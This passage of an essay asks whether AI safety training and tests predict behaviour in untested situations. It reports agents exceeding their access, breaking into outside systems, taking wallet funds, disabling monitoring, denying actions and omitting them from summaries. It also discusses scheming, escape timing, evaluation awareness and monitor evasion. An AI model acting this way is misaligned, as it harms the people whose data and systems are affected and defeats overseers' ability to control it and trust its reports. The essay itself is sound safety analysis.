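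If the AI can tell that the opportunity is staged, the test gives much weaker evidence. An AI might have learned "never escape correction" or only "never escape correction in an exercise". Both rules call for the same conduct in every exercise that the AI recognises as one, so a perfect record in those exercises is consistent with either. A model could learn the narrower rule without scheming, just as the CoinRun agents learned to go right. If the AI is scheming, further training on recognisable exercises may only teach it to behave better in exercises.

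A simulation therefore has to be more realistic when the model is better at spotting tests, and some situations, such as a world with ten years of new technology, would be very hard to fake convincingly. Carlsmith suggests that researchers might instead alter a model's beliefs directly through its activations, or add noise to its internals and see whether hidden tendencies come out. He doesn't think anyone can rely on either method. An imperfect simulation still has some use, because an AI that tries to escape from an obvious fake has revealed something worrying.

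### Familiar parts and small steps

One reply is that a chance to escape is a new combination of familiar elements. Lying to a supervisor, copying files without permission and acting unobserved are all common in training data, so a model that has learned to refuse each of them might refuse the combination too.

Carlsmith gives an example of novelty that shouldn't matter. Suppose an AI has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Throughout its training there is a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with nearly any task, and its developers train it never to press the button. To check whether it might press the button when it first meets a Dolphins fan, the developers can hold out fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills from training and test the AI with them first. If it leaves the button alone each time, they have no particular reason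 to worry that it will press the button when it meets a Dolphins fan.

The example works because a person's favourite team has nothing to do with the button. A real chance to escape is different because it changes how likely the AI is to succeed and what would happen to it afterwards, and the AI's restraint might have depended on both. Carlsmith accepts this limit.

A capable agent may also search for combinations instead of meeting them at random. Suppose that its training blocks 99.9% of the ways to reach some forbidden result. An agent that comes across one of these ways by accident will almost always stop, but an agent that wants the result and searches through 10,000 ways will find about ten that are open. Safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith takes it seriously but thinks it is worst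 when an AI has a great many routes to power and a strong long-term goal. Developers can reduce the number of routes, and they can try to build AIs that care mainly about whether an action follows their instructions, which gives the AIs less reason to search.

The other hope is to keep every shift small. Carlsmith recommends never raising an AI's abilities and giving it dangerous options at the same time. Developers should first make it more capable in a setting where it can do no great harm, study it thoroughly, and only then widen its options. He compares this to giving a kind and honest person access to your savings, which is much less risky than doing so just after they have taken an untested intelligence drug. One AI also doesn't have to stay safe all the way from human level to superintelligence, because each generation only has to be trustworthy enough to help build the next. An AI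 that could escape and then improve itself without limit only has to decide against escaping, and it makes that choice at its present level of ability.

This is sensible advice, and it answers much of Yudkowsky's worry about sudden leaps, provided that developers have the time and discipline to follow it. But a small change in circumstances can cause a large change in behaviour. Imagine an AI that would gain 10 units of whatever it values by escaping and lose 90 if it tried and failed. On average, it gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 90%. It would behave impeccably at 20%, 50% and 85%, which would reassure its developers, and then try to escape at 91%, even though the step from 85% to 91% is smaller than the earlier ones.

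Real models probably don't calculate so neatly. Some would misjudge their chances and try too early, which would warn their developers. Carlsmith mentions incompetence as one way schemers might give themselves away, though he remains very worried that others would slip through. He also thinks a first success with dangerous inputs would be meaningful evidence for later ones, although some element of "stepping into the unknown" may always remain.

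### Extending values to new cases

People often meet situations that their upbringing didn't cover, and most of them don't abandon their morals when they do. People who grew up before mobile phones were never taught whether to read a partner's text messages, but those who understood privacy could work out what to think about it. If models have learned human values from human text, perhaps they can do the same.

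Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes how people extend their values to new situations by adjusting their intuitions about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit. He sees this as close to out-of-distribution generalization, with the familiar cases as the training data. But there may be no objectively correct way to extend a value. Two people who agree about every familiar case might disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, even if both reason well. We may still care a great deal that an AI extends our values in our way, even if we cannot say exactly what that way is.

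This matters less for the worst outcomes, because killing people, escaping from a laboratory and lying about one's motives are plainly wrong by almost any extension of ordinary values. Manipulation is harder to judge. A superintelligent system would influence people whenever it talked to them, sometimes in ways they couldn't follow, and it would have to decide which kinds of influence they would object to if they understood. Even minor differences between its idea of manipulation and ours could then matter.

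Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be able to reason as people do about such cases and worries more about whether they will be disposed to. The human record also gives some reason to worry, since people given great power have often found new justifications for using it. Carlsmith says he would also be nervous about giving any human the option to take over the world. But he complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence and ignore good behaviour. The complaint is fair, because current models behave acceptably in many situations that nobody trained them on. This should count for something, though it counts for less in cases where they would have far more power.

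### Asking someone else to decide

An AI that could recognise an unfamiliar case and leave the decision to a person wouldn't have to extend its values correctly to that case. This is attractive because one habit could replace thousands of separate lessons.

The AI first has to notice that the case is unfamiliar, which is hard when, as in CoinRun, only the position of a coin has changed. Researchers have since tried to make agents in that game ask for help when they are outside their training. A crude rule, asking for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it, worked better than sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs. The rule suits a game in which an agent that ignores the coin gets stuck, but an agent in an office can complete the wrong task and report success without ever seeming stuck.

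Asking also helps only if the AI asks honestly and the person understands the case well enough to decide it. A scheming AI would not ask, or would ask only when the answer didn't matter to it, and a very persuasive AI could frame the question to get the answer it wanted. For today's systems, though, the more pressing problem is that an agent can notice that it may lack permission and then settle the question itself without asking, as happened in several incidents in 2026.

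### What agents did outside their limits in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported OpenAI's later disclosure that four other public services were affected. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

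OpenAI publishes a list of such cases. It had 19 entries by October, most of them from May or June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). Four new ones, all from June, appeared that month. In one, a model asked to look up public information entered an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data, then didn't tell the evaluators. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes simple lookups turning into break-ins. In another case, a government website blocked a model's request for hospital data, and the model kept trying until it got around the block. It expressed ethical doubts in its written reasoning at several stages but carried on each time.

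In the third case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed funds for a coding task and took them from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. As The Paypers reported in *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* (2026), the model considered whether this was ethical, decided that the owner had effectively abandoned the funds, and left the spending out of its final summary. The money was test currency with no market value, so the harm was trivial. The reasoning is more troubling, because the model recognised the ethical question but settled it without asking anyone. In the remaining case, an agent knew that it was not allowed to use the internet, found a way to do so, and kept developing the method after it had finished its task.

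Two more cases occurred in October during ordinary internal coding work. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, and another removed a program's link to a monitoring system and then denied doing so. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguard and had read routine instructions as permission to weaken it. Denar's *AI агентите ја презедоа контролата*, a Macedonian report that cites CNBC, adds that in the first case the monitor kept running and saving reports. OpenAI put neither case in its most serious category.

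Anthropic has been affected as well as OpenAI. In July, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations going back to April.

OpenAI suggests that the monitoring cases may be examples of "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agent tries too hard to finish its task, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. Yoshua Bengio's hypothesis about the Hugging Face attack is that graders rewarded successful cheating in earlier training because they didn't detect it, which would make cheating more likely later. The hospital case gives this some support, because the AI model that graded the answers did not consistently flag the unauthorized access. If Bengio is right, the training covered the relevant situations but rewarded the wrong behaviour, and more data of the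 same kind would make the problem worse.

None of these explanations involves a gap in the range of training situations, and the cases are poor evidence for one. Other people's money, private records and locked systems are among the most familiar moral subjects. None of the agents had a real chance to escape correction in Carlsmith's sense, because OpenAI and Anthropic could still investigate and change their models. The disclosures also don't show how common such behaviour is, as OpenAI has said of an earlier batch. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. This is an allegation, and even if it is true, the count doesn't give a rate without the number of tests.

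The incidents do bear on Yudkowsky's third step, that training must take place in safe conditions. Developers wrongly believed that some of these environments were isolated. The mistakes were survivable because the models were limited, but they show that a company can expose an AI to real systems without meaning to.

The wallet incident also shows a practical weakness in the small-steps strategy, which depends on finding out what went wrong at one step before taking the next. The incident happened on 26 June, but OpenAI did not identify it until 25 September. It had already begun releasing the successor model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, according to its own announcement.

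OpenAI found the fault in its next model before release. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI held the model back, as Carlsmith recommends, and could do so because the model misbehaved while people were checking.

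## What safety tests can and cannot predict

OpenAI had a clear reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model that passes its safety tests is harder to judge. These tests can be contaminated, just as image tests can. If a model has trained on the kind of scenario a test uses, a good result shows that training covered that scenario but gives little reason to expect good behaviour elsewhere.

A good score on a safety test can fail to predict behaviour outside tests if pretraining text describes the test, if developers train the model on similar scenarios, or if the model recognises that it is being tested. The last of these, evaluation awareness, isn't strictly contamination, because the model need not have met anything like the test before, but it has the same effect.

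### Tests that the web describes

When researchers publish a test, other researchers reuse it and people write about it online. Models that finish pretraining later can learn the scenario, the approved response and the fact that the scenario is a test. The models in Kutasov and colleagues' main experiments were too old to have learned about the blackmail scenario from such text, but newer models could have. A newer model's perfect score could come from better values or from training on text about the scenario.

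Tests of skill have this problem too, but the remedy is simpler. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

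OpenAI wanted to know whether Astra could attack that kind of software, so new flaws of the same kind made a good test. A new blackmail scenario would be less useful as a safety test, because developers mainly want to know how a model will behave in situations they didn't think to test. A safety test therefore has to be new in kind as well as in wording.

### Training on scenarios like the test

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the honeypot evaluations nearly eliminated misconduct such as blackmail on those evaluations, but did not reduce misconduct on broader, held-out automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

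Anthropic used this kind of data in only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow fault, such as a particular jailbreak, because the test then covers the whole problem.

Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by trying many training methods and keeping the one that scores best. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, discusses the risks of contamination and of "Goodharting", or optimizing a measure until it stops tracking what people care about.

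One safeguard is to write the test after training has ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests, both of which start just after an agent's action has been blocked. In the first, a second model has refused permission for a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra did so in none. In the second, an access error or a content restriction has blocked the agent. Sol tried to get around the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

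OpenAI wrote a third test after the Hugging Face attack. It used some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and added an easier, off-limits target nearby that also held an answer. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, although it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it built no training exercises to match this test, but that its training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks.

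Astra could not have memorized these tests, and its improvement over Sol is large. But as in the 2023 CLIP experiment, excluding test items from training does not exclude their domain. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, suggests that the good behaviour extended only partly to similar situations. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked simulated outside targets, such as open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra's perfect record on OpenAI's planted target would not have predicted a 12% rate in such a closely related test.

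### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI suggests that when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, evaluators can treat the test much like one the model saw in training. Such reasoning has become common. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives newer figures for how often a model's written reasoning showed awareness.

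| Setting | Model | Runs showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The real coding work behind the simulation | Several models | 0.76% |

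Apollo's six test environments probe for deception and sabotage, which probably makes them easier to recognize as tests. For the simulation, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. Each model redid the last turn of each task while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI then showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of one real and one simulated run and asked which was real. It chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the simulation was fairly realistic.

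Apollo rightly concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given that testing lasted only three days and the model reported recognising the test about half the time.

The figures based on what models write are also likely to be too low. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, reports that evaluation awareness is significant and that the model does not always express it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for awareness in models' internal activations. In every model tested, a simple classifier could detect from these activations whether the model was being evaluated, though its minimum accuracy was modest (above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing).

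The same work followed the open Olmo models through training. The signal already existed after pretraining, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed stable. But artificially strengthening or weakening it changed behaviour more after each successive training stage. Post-training may therefore do less to teach a model to recognise tests than to link that recognition to its behaviour.

Measurements don't always agree, even within one company. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic found more written awareness in Opus 4.8 than in its other recent models. Data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seems confident that the Petri result is wrong. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz writes that in November OpenAI reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

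Test awareness matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the Codex simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol. It received about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so the awareness Astra expressed does not explain its improvement. However, the monitor assigned flags based on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Some of the drop may therefore reflect misconduct that the monitor missed.

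A model that recognises a test might also behave worse, because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. AISI says that if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be simulated, the results are notably weaker evidence about the real world. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated before breaking out of their limits.

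### What a perfect record proves

Suppose that a test is uncontaminated and the model never fails it. If the model's true failure rate in that kind of situation is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails 0.3% of the time, the chance that it passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make this even less likely, so 1,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.3%. In general, when no test fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

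This limit applies only to the kind of situation that the tests sampled. Suppose that 5% of the situations a model meets in deployment are of some other kind, and that nobody knows anything about its conduct there. Its failure rate in those situations could be as high as 100%, so the overall limit is

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.3%

Nearly all of this comes from the untested share, and running more tests of the same kind barely lowers it.

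| Clean tests | Limit in tested situations | Overall limit, 5% untested | Overall limit, 1% untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

The 5.3% is an upper limit. The true failure rate is probably far lower, because models behave acceptably in many situations that nobody tested, but the tests themselves don't show this. Even a rough estimate of how often the model fails in untested situations would help a lot. If another experiment showed that it fails at most 10% of the time there, the overall limit after 1,000 clean tests would fall from 5.3% to about 0.8%.

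The calculation also assumes independent tests, but safety tests often repeat a few scenarios many times. For example, 25 clean runs of each of 40 scenarios make 1,000 runs, but only 40 draws from the range of possible scenarios. These results would still be consistent with a model that reliably misbehaves in about 7% of possible scenarios.

Apollo's results for Astra show how narrow the tested kind can be. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified none of the data labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Taken alone, that record would limit the failure rate to about 0.015%. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, which is more than ten times that limit. The two versions shared the same task and differed in what the prompt said about consequences. (GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100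 runs, so Astra's record is still much better.)

Evaluation awareness further reduces the evidence. At maximum effort, Astra recognised about half of its tests. If a model does the same on 1,000 tests, and only the other half show how it acts when it believes the stakes are real, the limit doubles to about 0.6%. Even this assumes that evaluators know which tests the model recognised, which is doubtful because models don't always express their awareness.

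### A held-out-domain experiment for safety

More tests of the same kind can't reveal how a model behaves in the untested share. An experiment like the one on image styles could at least estimate how much good conduct extends to a domain that safety training left out. It might work like this:

1. Choose a rule, such as asking before exceeding one's authority, and several domains of work, such as bookkeeping, software maintenance and hospital records.
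2. Pretrain a model on known data that contains no descriptions of the tests.
3. Train the model until it is skilled in every domain.
4. Make three copies. Give one safety training in all the domains and another the same amount of safety training in every domain except hospital records. Give the third none.
5. Test all three on hospital records, using distinguishing cases in which following the rule makes the task harder. Measure their success on ordinary hospital tasks separately.
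6. Repeat with tests that are progressively less like the safety training, from an unfamiliar hospital to an unfamiliar kind of temptation.

Suppose the copy without safety training breaks the rule in 40% of hospital cases, the fully trained copy in 4%, and the copy that never had safety training on hospital records in 13%. Safety training in other domains then achieved (40 − 13) / (40 − 4), or 75%, of the reduction that full training achieved. A figure near zero would support the coverage argument, and one near 100% would support the view that good conduct generalizes through understanding or character. The separate skill score matters because a model that can't operate the hospital's system may look obedient, just as Olmo may have looked safe in Welsh because its Welsh was poor.

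Several teams have carried out parts of this design. OpenAI's midtraining study came close to the full version, with a known set of added documents and tests at three distances from them. It also measured skill separately, and the three versions of the model scored about the same on science and programming questions. But it did not control for evaluation awareness or for what the model had learned in standard pretraining.

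Neuwinger and colleagues left 16 languages out of safety training, which is the clearest case of holding out whole domains. But they did not filter the pretraining data or measure each model's fluency in those languages. Tice and colleagues did control pretraining, but their models were small and they tested them mostly with multiple-choice questions.

The robot trials of Sun and colleagues clearly measure the gap between what models say and what they do. The trials can't show that missing safety data caused the gap, because the researchers did not control what the seven commercial models were trained on. The researchers add that models would refuse more if they were aware of being tested, so these models might refuse even less outside a test.

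None of these experiments combines all the controls. An experiment that did would be expensive, because each change to the pretraining data means training another model from scratch. A cheaper version would hold domains out of post-training only. Companies could run it with data they already have. It would show whether safety training has to include a domain, but not whether pretraining had already prepared the model for that domain.

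### What developers claim about untested situations

OpenAI mainly claims that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the published tests support this. On September 9, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the tests' limits. It now says that the results provide "some evidence of generalization", but that observing no failures does not show that the model will respect every restriction in other settings. It also says that a rate of zero on the planted hacking target gives limited evidence about other tasks.

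The Codex simulation somewhat reduces the untested share because its tasks came from real work. Astra received 34 serious flags in the 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used the key to read Slack messages. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from what outside customers do, so this rate does not directly measure safety in public use.

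OpenAI relies partly on monitoring to catch what the tests miss, and has extended it to all outside use of Astra with tools. This is sensible, since a monitor can catch misconduct in situations that nobody planned for. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors in some tests.

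Anthropic makes a broader claim in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, where it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". According to thezvi, it had rated the risk for Opus 4.8 as very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November commentary on the next Claude model, thezvi tentatively agreed with a rating of "low" but complained that such ratings come down to an overall judgement after the company has gathered its data.

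The argument for such a rating resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview sets out a threat model and then several kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and assessments of capabilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning out of sight. Evidence about capabilities doesn't depend on the model behaving well in untested situations, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its goals are. But this evidence becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, and developers then have to rely more on predicting how models will behave.
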